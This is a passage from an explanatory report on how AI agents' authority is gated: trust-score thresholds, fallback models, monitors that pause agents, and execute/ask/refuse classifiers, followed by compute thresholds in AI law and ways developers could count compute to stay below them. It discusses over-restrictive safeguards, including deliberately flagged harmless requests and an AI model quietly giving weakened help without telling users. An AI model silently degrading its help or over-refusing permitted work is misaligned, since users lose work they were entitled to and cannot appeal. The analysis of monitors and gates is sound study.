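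Noise creates the opposite problem. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 8% of readings will be more than 0.10 below the previous one even when nothing has changed. These false drops reset the count of good readings and sometimes lower the agent's level. The simulated scores varied much less between intervals, so the study does not show how TRAP would perform with a noisy language model as the judge.

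Shihab and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a second trigger that compares the score with the agent's present level. A sharp drop would still cut authority immediately, and a low score would eventually cut it too. If the second trigger worked like the downward half of the symmetric rule, it would presumably reduce the excess in slow declines to about ten intervals. Reducing it much further would require a smaller margin or fewer readings, and either would make flapping more likely.

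Other asymmetric rules already have such a trigger. Zagarella's rule tightens when the pass rate falls below a fixed value, and Weber and Taneja's tightens when the correction rate rises above a fixed value, however slowly the rate changes. The weakness is in TRAP's trigger, so the study is not a good argument against asymmetry in general.

The study also used artificial trust, stability and risk values. No AI agent took part, and the levels had no actual permissions attached. "Excess authority" means only that an agent's level was higher than its score justified, so the measure depends on the same score that the rule uses. The finding about slow declines is still reliable, because it follows directly from the steps of the rule.

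### Same condition, different authority

Like any rule with memory, TRAP is path dependent. In an analysis carried over from earlier work, the team constructed pairs of histories that ended with exactly the same trust, stability and risk. For each of 50 final conditions, with scores between 0.484 and 0.548, they found agents three levels apart. For example, at a trust of 0.68, a stability of 0.76 and a risk of 0.16, which give a score of 0.536, one agent arrived with level 0 and another with level 3. The gap can be wider, since an agent could also arrive with level 4.

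The team chose those histories to be as different as possible, but smaller gaps were common in ordinary simulations. With the finest groupings, about half of the recurring conditions appeared at two or more levels of authority. Some of these cases came from a single agent passing through the same condition twice.

Whether the difference is unfair depends on how well an agent's history predicts future risk. In the example at the start of this section, an agent that has just failed a check and an agent with a clean record might both pass the next one. The first is still much more likely to be faulty, so it makes sense for an operator to use that evidence and trust it less.

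This argument justifies a difference that shrinks as new evidence comes in, but under TRAP the difference shrinks only partly. If the score stays at 0.536, the agent at level 0 rises through level 1 to level 2 within six intervals and stops there, because the next promotion requires 0.55. The other agent stays at level 3. After a thousand further intervals of identical behaviour, the two would still be one level apart, although their old difference would by then be very weak evidence.

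At low scores, the whole gap in authority can last. A score of 0.22 matches level 1, but an agent that slid there slowly from 0.60 still has level 3, while an agent at level 0 cannot start rising until its score reaches at least 0.25. This would be hard to defend as caution about a bad record, since the first agent has extra authority only because it got worse gradually. The main fault is that TRAP leaves too much authority with agents in slow decline. A trigger based on the score itself would remove most of that advantage.

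A new agent immediately receives the level that matches its score, so restarting the agent at level 0 with a score of 0.536 would move it straight to level 3. Slow recovery works only if the agent keeps its record through restarts, copies and changes of name. But if the operator has replaced the underlying model, the old record may be a poor guide to how the new model behaves, and some fresh start is reasonable.

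Two customers with the same software and the same current results could get very different service because of past events. Agents may have no claim to equal treatment, but the people who use them can reasonably complain. An operator should be able to tell the worse-off customer which past events still count and what would cancel their effect. Shihab and colleagues conclude that an authority level does not reliably summarize an agent's present condition.

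### Whether a single score should decide

A more basic objection is that no weighted score should authorise an action with serious consequences, however well the thresholds work. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that adding up safety conditions lets a good result on one make up for a failure on another. For example, under TRAP's formula, an agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.80 at zero risk, which gives it level 5. At maximum risk it still scores 0.60 and qualifies for level 3.

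Zabolotnii instead proposes a set of mandatory checks. The agent may act only if it passes all of them, and an unknown result counts as a failure. Scores can still help decide which cases need attention, and low confidence may reduce an agent's authority, but high confidence never exempts it from a check.

A weighted score can imitate such checks if the operator sets it strictly enough. Suppose each condition i is either violated (mᵢ = 1) or not (mᵢ = 0), and has a positive weight wᵢ. The gate refuses an action when

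w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … ≥ τ.

Zabolotnii proves that comparing a weighted sum of violations with a threshold τ gives the same decisions as separate checks exactly when τ is no greater than the smallest weight, so that any single violation causes a refusal. The proof assumes that each condition is sometimes the only one violated. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, τ can be at most 0.25. A software vendor's published example used a threshold of 0.6, at which no single violation causes a refusal.

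In a test on 174 constructed cases involving a coding agent, the weighted score with the vendor's settings allowed 56 of the 63 actions that the gate should have blocked. After tuning, it made the same decisions as the separate checks. The proof covers only yes-or-no conditions. Zabolotnii also wrote the checks and most of the cases. On 124 further cases, which another company's AI model wrote without seeing the checks, both methods wrongly allowed the same 35 of 79 actions. Separate checks prevent one condition from compensating for another, but they miss problems that no check covers.

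The objection is convincing for conditions that nobody should trade away, such as whether a user may see another organisation's data. The agent gate by Ali and colleagues enforces that condition with a fixed rule, separate from its risk score, and the fixed rules stopped nearly all the attacks that the gate caught. The objection is weaker for matters of degree, such as how many payments an agent may make before someone reviews them, because those require some way of weighing evidence.

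If separate checks replace the score, each check still needs a rule for restoring authority, such as different thresholds for losing and regaining it, or several passes in a row. Without such a rule, a check that compares a noisy measurement with a limit can flap like any other threshold, and a list of checks can flap more often than a single check. An agent that has to pass ten independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false failure, will be wrongly blocked about 10% of the time.

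*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's authority depends on which evidence about it applies under current conditions. A trading agent, for example, may have passed tests only under normal market volatility. If the market becomes more volatile, the evidence no longer applies, and the agent may have to get human approval for each trade. It can regain its authority when the evidence applies again or when new evidence becomes available.

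Every change in an agent's authority in this system creates a new version number, and the gate rejects orders authorised under an old number. This prevents a queued order from going through after the agent has lost the right to place it. But if volatility hovers around the limit, each crossing could send all the waiting orders back for authorisation. Shajari tested the loss and recovery of authority in scripted trading scenarios.

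Zabolotnii's design has a similar drawback. A human approval lapses if the information behind it changes before the agent acts. For example, an agent preparing a medication order can't rely on a doctor's approval if the patient's list of medicines has changed since the doctor gave it. If the list keeps changing, the order may need repeated approval while the patient waits. Zabolotnii acknowledges that blocking an action whenever a check fails can cause harm, including delayed care. In such cases a needless restriction may do as much harm as a missed danger, and the usual argument for restricting first no longer holds.

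## Refusals, weaker fallback models and graded limits

The harm done by a needless restriction depends on what the gate takes away. When a doctor's order has an uncertain risk score, the gate could block the order or require the doctor to confirm it. With confirmation, the same small error in the score would take up a few seconds of the doctor's time instead of delaying treatment.

The next table compares five common responses. Many of the details come from two support pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

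| Response | What the user loses | What it covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer | One request | The user rewords the request or gives up |
| Weaker model | Some quality | The rest of the conversation, in Anthropic's apps | The user switches back |
| Human approval | Time, and the ability to leave the agent alone | One action or task | The user decides |
| Rate limit | Speed or volume | Usually an account | The allowance refills |
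| Suspension | All access to the model | One user or a whole organisation | After seven days at OpenAI, or on appeal |

The third column shows how much past decisions affect later ones. A simple refusal doesn't affect the decision on the next request, but a suspension applies to all of the user's requests for a week.

### A weaker answer instead of none

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called this fallback a far better experience than a refusal and said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

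On cybersecurity tasks, the switch removes most of the stronger model's advantage, as Anthropic intended. According to Anthropic's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored far higher.

When the gate flags a harmless request, the user's loss depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a test of scientific research, while Opus 5, which now answers flagged biology requests, scored 29.0%. On a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. Opus 5 therefore achieved 55% of the stronger model's score on the first test and 86% on the second, whereas a refusal gives the user nothing. The earlier Fable 5 scored below Opus 5 on both tests, so its users might have lost nothing by the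 switch for similar work.

Software developers face a bigger drop in service by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a program connected directly to the model gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. The refusal arrives as a normal response with no content, so a program that doesn't check for it could mistake it for an empty answer. Even with a fallback, the refusal stands if the weaker model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those in biology, where it says false positives are rare.

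OpenAI has used fallback models too. Its February 2026 system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex says the company routed some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model. For GPT-5.6, an OpenAI help page says users can instead choose to wait for an extra safety check or retry with a faster, weaker model.

### How long the gate remembers

In Anthropic's apps, one flagged request moves the rest of the conversation to Opus. The user can switch back at any time, but the flagged message remains and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. For programs with a fallback set up, later requests in the conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This works much like a dwell time, although its purpose is to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again.

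The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user didn't write, and may never have seen, can trigger a switch to the weaker model.

If an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may apply extra checks to every request from it for a time, whatever the subject. New risky activity extends this period, and telling OpenAI that a check was a mistake does not immediately end the extra checks.

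A rule like this can become almost permanent for people whose normal work looks suspicious. Suppose a security researcher sends 200 harmless requests a day, the gate has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, and the extra checks end after one day without a flag. Only about one day in seven would pass without a flag. If the rule required a week without flags, the checks would practically never end. OpenAI does not give a fixed duration, but it does let security professionals apply for a programme with fewer restrictions on approved work, which gives them a way to reduce the restrictions that does not depend on going without flags.

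Suspensions can also affect people who did nothing suspicious. When cybersecurity activity exceeds OpenAI's thresholds and the developer has given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may revoke one user's access after human review and warnings. Without separate identifiers, it may revoke the whole organisation's access, so one customer's activity could cut off all the other customers of an app.

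Human approval usually has a much narrower scope. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an agent when it may be doing something the user did not authorise. ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex may then ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. A task running through the API, the interface for other software, stops. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* gives transfers of sensitive data and destructive changes as examples, and says that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake.

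A coding agent can also be made to return to human approval after a set number of blocked actions. How soon this happens depends on whether the count resets after an allowed action. If a gate wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, independently of one another, an agent would reach three blocks in total after 150 harmless actions on average, but three in a row only after about 128,000. Real agents would probably reach three in a row much sooner, because they may retry a blocked action in nearly the same form.

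### Wrongful triggers and corrections

Anthropic's figure of 5% includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not an error rate. It also averages over very different users. At launch, Fable 5 fell back on most biology and chemistry requests, so a biologist might have run into the restriction in almost every session. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because of its safeguards. Fallback rates varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

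Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In late June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

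The biggest published correction came on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the new classifier is right about the requests it now allows, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks in the test was unnecessary. Fable 5.1 then reduced cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by about 60%, partly because Anthropic changed its policy to let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

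The GPT-5.3-Codex system card contains more direct evidence of errors. OpenAI tested how well its monitor separated harmful and high-risk cybersecurity content from everything else. The test used difficult examples, including borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses that the monitor flagged belonged in the restricted categories. It missed 22.2% of restricted prompts and 11.2% of restricted responses. Because the examples were difficult, the rates in ordinary use could be very different. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

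These errors matter more when they accumulate. OpenAI also kept a record of strikes against each account and required people who often used high-risk cybersecurity functions to verify their identity. As well as blocking an answer, a false flag could bring some users closer to losing access.

Complaints from users show how hard it can be to reverse a suspension. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a paying customer wrote that the deactivation had also locked them out of the help chat and stopped their work, and that their appeal was still pending. In another thread, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a reply suggested that an ordinary web-page editor might have set off the detector, but said only a manual review could confirm the cause. Neither case shows how common such mistakes are, and the companies do not appear to publish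 how often appeals succeed.

### The size of each step

Suppose full permission is worth 100 to a user. With a single cutoff, an error that pushes the score over the line costs 100. With five equal steps, an error that crosses one boundary costs 20. A linear ramp reduces permission gradually between a lower score L and an upper score U, so at a score of r it is worth

100 × (U − r)/(U − L).

On a ramp from L to U, an error of e points changes the limit by 100e/(U − L) percentage points. If the ramp runs from 40 to 90, an error of two points changes the limit by 4 percentage points.

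Smaller steps also expose more people to errors. Suppose users' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every measured score is two points too high. The single cutoff is at 65, and the five steps are at 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85.

| Rule | Users who lose something | Loss for each | Average loss over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Five steps | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Linear ramp | 52% | up to 4 | 2 |

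The average loss is the same in every row. Grading divides the loss into smaller steps, which helps if losing everything is more than five times as bad as losing a fifth. This is often true because a user who keeps most of a service can usually finish the job. But if most users have low scores, a restriction that begins at 40 or 45 could raise the average loss, because more users have scores in the lower range it covers.

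The same arithmetic applies when a risk score is too low. A dangerous user whose true risk is just above a single cutoff could receive full permission by mistake, whereas the same error at one step of a graded limit would give the user only an extra fifth of full permission.

A rate limit is the easiest restriction to grade, because an operator can set it at any number of requests per hour. It works well against harm that grows with volume, such as spam or scanning thousands of computers for weaknesses, but does little when a single successful request is enough to cause the harm.

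### Where grading stops working

Each extra boundary adds another point where a gate can switch back and forth. If the five boundaries are ten points apart and the score has independent noise with a standard deviation of five points, the level changes at about half of all checks for any true score in the middle of the range, whereas a single cutoff causes frequent changes only for scores close to it. Each change on the five-step scale is smaller, but a user whose allowance keeps changing may find it harder to plan than one who is consistently refused.

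Graded limits are also harder to explain. OpenAI's Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher-risk, so two people can send the same request and get different answers. Users may not realize that anything is missing when they get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

Anthropic tried an invisible limit of this kind and quickly replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 originally gave weakened help with some work on developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. The software developer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry" and quoted Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". The complaint was reasonable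 despite the small percentage, because a user who doesn't know about a restriction cannot appeal against it, rephrase the request or use another tool.

Some actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a database, cannot be partly permitted. An operator can still set graded conditions, such as capping the payment, delaying it, or moving deleted files to a recovery folder. If that isn't possible, the most useful middle option is to ask a person.

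### Execute, ask or refuse

In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built a small language model that includes that middle option. It reviews each action an agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. Its inputs are the task, the earlier steps, the type of service and sometimes a note about the user's preferences. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm every irreversible change, while another might have already approved routine changes.

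To train and test it, the researchers ran agents on nine working office systems, including a password store, a database and a patient records system, all filled with invented data. They added examples from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. The main collection had 9,203 steps, with 1,436 kept for testing. The researchers held back the email system as a separate test.

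For each step the model gives a probability to executing (pE), asking (pA) and refusing (pR). The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If pR is at least as large as both of the others, refuse.
2. Otherwise, execute if pE/(pE + pA) is at least τ.
3. Otherwise, ask.

An operator can change τ, the threshold between executing and asking, without retraining the model, but τ does not affect refusals. At τ = 0.68, Safety Sentry made the right choice on 91.0% of test steps. It asked on 5.05% of the steps it should have executed, and executed 4.96% of the steps it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model in the comparison, was right 72.7% of the time, but it had only instructions, whereas Safety Sentry had trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same rules.

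At a 5% rate of needless questions, almost two-thirds of harmless 20-step tasks would include at least one if errors were independent. On the unfamiliar email system, the rate rose to 16.5%, although overall accuracy was still 85.4%. A needless question does much less harm than a needless refusal, provided the user keeps reading the questions before answering.

The team also found the best threshold for three individual services: 0.78 for the password store, 0.50 for the database and 0.38 for a system that handles support tickets. If the model gives probabilities of 0.55 to executing, 0.35 to asking and 0.10 to refusing, the ratio in the second rule is 0.61. With those probabilities, the gate would ask the user on the password store but execute the action on the other two services.

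Setting stricter thresholds for riskier services is sensible, but the differences that Chen and colleagues present as evidence do not establish the need for it. The team chose each threshold to minimise the sum of the two error rates, which treats a needless question as being as bad as a missed one on every service. The differences therefore reflect how well the model's probabilities fit each service, not how much damage a mistake would do there. The test set also had an average of only 86 steps for each of the eight office systems used in training, so the best thresholds could easily shift with more data. An operator who wanted to account for the harm from a leaked password might need a threshold above 0.78.

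The gate can also switch from refusing to executing without passing through asking. With probabilities of 0.44 for executing, 0.10 for asking and 0.46 for refusing, it refuses. If two percentage points move from refusing to executing, the second rule gives 0.46/0.56 = 0.82, and the gate executes the action, even at the password store's threshold. The formula leaves out the 44% probability that refusal was right. An operator could prevent this by also requiring the gate to ask whenever the probability of refusal is above a modest level, such as 20%.

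## Staying just below a legal threshold

A company can often control the quantity that a legal threshold is based on, such as how many people it hires or how much computation it buys. If one more unit would bring a large extra cost, the company has a reason to stay just below the threshold. A user seldom has this kind of control over the risk score that a gate calculates.

Economists call a threshold at which the total cost jumps a "notch". Most income taxes avoid notches by applying each higher rate only to the income above its threshold. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a notch, since a provider takes on the full set of extra duties whether its model exceeds the threshold by 1% or by a factor of ten.

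### Bunching in Pakistani tax returns

In the late 2000s, Pakistan's income tax had a notch at the edge of every bracket, because moving up a bracket raised the rate on a person's entire income. At 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees. If the rate rose there from 10% to 12.5%, which would fit that jump, someone who earned 500,000 rupees kept 450,000, while someone who earned 510,000 kept only 446,250. Anyone who earned between 500,000 and about 514,000 could have kept more by working less and earning only 500,000.

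Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, used these notches to measure avoidance. A version of the study in Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, covers about 4 million tax returns from 2006 to 2009. The method works like this:

1. Count the taxpayers in each narrow band of income, here 500 rupees wide.
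2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the notch. The curve estimates how many people each band would hold if there were no notch.
3. Compare the excess of people below the notch with the shortfall above it. Widen the gap in the data until the two are equal, since the people who moved below the line must have come from above it.
4. Count the people who remain in the range where nobody gains by staying. If 80% of the expected number are still there, only one person in five responded, and the bunching would be five times larger if everyone did.

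Many self-employed people report round incomes, and the notches are also at round numbers, so the main analysis leaves out anyone who reported an income in whole thousands.

Incomes bunched below every notch. At four of the higher notches, the excess number of self-employed people was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number normally expected in one band, and the most responsive people had lowered their incomes by about 10%. Yet 51% to 86% of those who could have gained by moving below the line had not moved. Among wage earners, who have less control over their incomes, about 90% had not.

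The most convincing evidence that the notches caused the bunching comes from a reform. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), reports that in 2008 the government let wage earners choose a schedule without notches. The bunching and the gaps above the old notches then disappeared.

Many people seem to have missed the chance to save tax because they did not understand the system. Between 15% and 30% of those just above a tax threshold had calculated a tax bill that didn't match their income, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below. A large AI developer has lawyers and plans its training months ahead, so it is much less likely to overlook a threshold.

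### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. These include setting up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan, and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies the effect of this threshold using tax records that cover all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Its main estimates use data on manufacturers in 2000.

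The number of firms usually falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. More firms than expected have about 46 to 49 employees, fewer than expected have 50 to about 58, and beyond that the line continues at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues used all three features to estimate how much the duties cost.

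They found that the cost jumps by about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or roughly €6,700, at 50 employees, and then grows by 2.3% of a wage for each further employee. The 2.3% depends on an assumption about how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow, and other plausible assumptions gave figures from 0.7% to 5.9%.

The effect seems to last. Firms with 49 employees were three times as likely as firms with 47 to be exactly the same size a year later (12% against 4%). Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. These figures leave out wider benefits of the duties, such as lower public health costs if accidents fall.

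Researchers seriously dispute how much of the bunching is real. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* finds a peak at 49 employees in the firm sizes that employers declare to the tax authorities, but not in the sizes that researchers calculate from individual workers' social security records. It concludes that many employers manipulate the figure they declare. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion.

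Garicano and colleagues did find a break in worker-level records, though a fainter one. They doubt that misreporting explains much, partly because firms just below the line also differ in ways they have little reason to fake. Their employees work about 3.6% more hours a year, and the firms invest more per worker. Some firms may stay small while others only claim to be. If misreporting is common, however, the 2.3% partly measures how easily firms could misreport without being caught, and the true cost of the duties may be lower.

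### When it pays to shrink a model

The same reasoning applies to a developer choosing how much compute to use. The following example is illustrative, and its dollar figures are invented.

Let c* be the compute that a developer would use if there were no rule, and c the compute that it actually uses. Choosing c instead of c* loses it

(k/2) × (ln c − ln c*)²,

where k measures how much the amount of compute matters to the model's value. If k is $40 million, using 10% less than the ideal amount loses about $220,000, and using half as much loses $9.6 million.

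Crossing the threshold T costs a further K. A developer whose ideal model is above T can train it and pay K, or shrink it to the threshold and accept the loss in value. Shrinking is cheaper if

ln(c*/T) < √(2K/k).

With K at $5 million, the right-hand side is 0.5, so developers shrink any model planned at between 1 and 1.65 times the threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a developer that wanted to use 1.4 × 10^25 would lose about $2.3 million by shrinking its model and save $5 million. A developer that wanted to use 1.8 × 10^25 would lose $6.9 million by shrinking, so it would cross the threshold.

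| Cost of crossing (K) | Largest planned model that shrinks |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.05 × T |
| $1 million | 1.25 × T |
| $5 million | 1.65 × T |
| $10 million | 2.03 × T |
| $20 million | 2.72 × T |

Even if the cost of crossing, K, fell by 99%, from $5 million to $50,000, some developers would still stay below the threshold. A small cut in compute barely harms the model and saves all of K. This may be why a jump of only €6,700 a year could leave a visible gap in the French data.

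A developer that wanted to use 10^26 FLOP would shrink its model to 10^25 FLOP only if crossing the threshold cost more than $106 million.

Hysteresis can reduce how often companies move in and out of the tier, but it can also lead more of them to avoid entering it. Suppose the $5 million is the cost of one year in the tier, and lawmakers add a minimum stay of two years. For a developer that expected to leave after a year, K doubles to $10 million, and the limit rises from 1.65 to 2.03 times the threshold. If planned models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the share that developers would shrink would rise from 22% to 31%.

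The minimum stay has no such effect on a developer that already expected to remain in the tier for years. It also matters little when the threshold is based on training compute, which cannot fall. The effect should be strongest for a measure like user numbers, where a company might expect to exceed the threshold only briefly.

French firms face a choice of this kind at 50 employees. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the duties as a one-time cost on first reaching 50 employees, followed by a continuing tax on payroll. Garicano and colleagues found that firms that had employed 50 or more people in the previous five years still bunched at 49. A large part of the cost must therefore recur, because a firm that had already paid a purely one-time cost would have no reason to stay below 50 again.

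### Looking for bunching among AI models

None of the research discussed in this section identifies a developer that has reduced its training compute to avoid a rule. Evidence of this would most naturally appear in a count of models by compute, as an excess just below a legal threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses such a count and describes a few models near the frontier and many smaller ones, but it does not test for that excess.

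The data would not suit such a test well. Epoch AI expresses each model's compute as a fraction of the largest training run, and because the largest run keeps growing, a cluster at a fixed 10^25 FLOP would be spread across the chart. The distribution also ends in 2024, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Many developers do not publish their compute, and the dataset had figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023.

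Errors in the estimates could also hide the pattern. In the French model, raising the standard deviation of the measurement error to 0.5 on a logarithmic scale makes the bulge and gap almost impossible to see. Estimates are then often more than 65% too high or 40% too low, and errors this large are quite possible when outsiders infer compute from a model's size and hardware.

A cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP would not prove avoidance, because developers have other reasons to train smaller models. A cluster that formed after the law was passed, with a gap above it, would be stronger evidence, as would internal documents showing that a developer changed its plans.

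There is some indirect evidence that avoidance is not widespread. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP during 2026, which suggests that many developers find the duties acceptable, or at least preferable to settling for a weaker model. But this is weak evidence about developers whose best model would be only slightly over the threshold.

### What counts as training compute

A developer may be able to stay below the threshold without accepting a weaker model, either by getting the same abilities from computation that the law doesn't count or by counting less of what it used. The European Commission accepts a 30% error margin, so a developer could report a figure just under 10^25 when the true total was up to 1.3 × 10^25.

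*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several such gaps in the AI Act and in a 2023 US executive order. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. A developer could have trained a model to just under the threshold, then continued training it and called that fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning would prevent this, but fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, and regulators could hardly track the tens of thousands of modified models that people publish.

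Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one step or several. They chose this figure because a standard formula for how models improve with scale implies that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's measured error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation.

This fix creates a new notch because fine-tuning counts only above a certain share of the original training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 14% would count as 9 × 10^25, below the US threshold, although its true total was 1.03 × 10^26. With 16%, all the fine-tuning would count and the model would exceed the threshold. The AI Act's cumulative count includes fine-tuning, so it has no such notch.

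Distillation is harder to deal with. It means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which can give the student similar abilities for much less compute. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. Neither the order nor the AI Act addresses the reuse of models in this way.

One proposed fix is to cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for models that reuse earlier ones, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU, because reuse can save up to about 90% of the compute. But 90% is near the top of the range of savings. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, which would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^24 would cover many models that are far less capable than those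 the rule is meant to cover.

Developers can also save compute by enlarging a trained model instead of training one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at 20% to 76%. They propose a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for enlarged models in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a cautious regulator.

Inference, the computation a model uses to answer a request, raises a different problem because a model can often do better by producing many attempts or reasoning for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. They propose counting the equivalent training compute toward the model's total, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run in this way would count as 10^26.

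Counting inference compute toward the threshold would cover some capable systems that the present count misses, but it would give up the stability that is a main advantage of training compute. The amount of inference can change from one request to the next, and the developer may not control it. A customer could move a model across the threshold and back by changing a setting. Using more inference to stay below a training threshold is also expensive, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, because every answer costs more.

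### How much of a project to include

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything a developer spends on technical work for the whole project, not just the final model. This includes data preparation, teacher models and discarded training runs. They would exclude other people's freely available resources and work that only reduces risks to society. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that regulators could audit.

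The choice of what to count can decide whether a project is in the tier. Suppose a developer makes the following model.

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Discarded runs | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 8.0 × 10^24 |

The main run alone is well under 10^25. Adding synthetic data and fine-tuning, which the AI Act names, brings the total to 7.5 × 10^24. Under the rule Casper and colleagues propose, the total would be 1.75 × 10^25.

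The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out discarded runs and counting only end-to-end training. Casper and colleagues reply that developers could then move much of their work into exempt activities. They give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, not including the cost of the teacher model that helped train it.

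The industry's position has some merit. A failed run doesn't make the released model more dangerous, so counting it weakens the connection between compute and capability. A careful developer that tries six small designs before choosing one could cross the threshold with a fairly weak model. But Casper and colleagues have the better argument about teacher models, because a student model's abilities come partly from its teacher's training.

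Their exemption for open resources also needs a safeguard. A developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again, and claim that the first half of the training doesn't count toward the threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything that the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. This would stop the obvious trick, but a developer could still get around the rule by waiting longer.

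### The case against compute thresholds

If so many techniques reduce the compute a given ability requires, perhaps laws should not use compute thresholds at all. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued for this in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*.

Ball's main point is that compute is a cost, so AI developers already want to use less of it. A threshold gives them one more reason to do so, whereas laws that regulate banks by size at least work against most companies' desire to grow. Ball gives the example of Cohere, whose open model outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

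Ball thinks this leaves lawmakers with two bad choices. They can keep raising the threshold so that it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon build equally capable models with less compute. Or they can leave it unchanged, and the rule will cover much of the industry as compute gets cheaper. Ball would accept reporting requirements for the very largest training runs, but would otherwise rely on existing law and technical standards for testing.

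The forecast about a fixed threshold looks sound. Epoch AI's middle projection is that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

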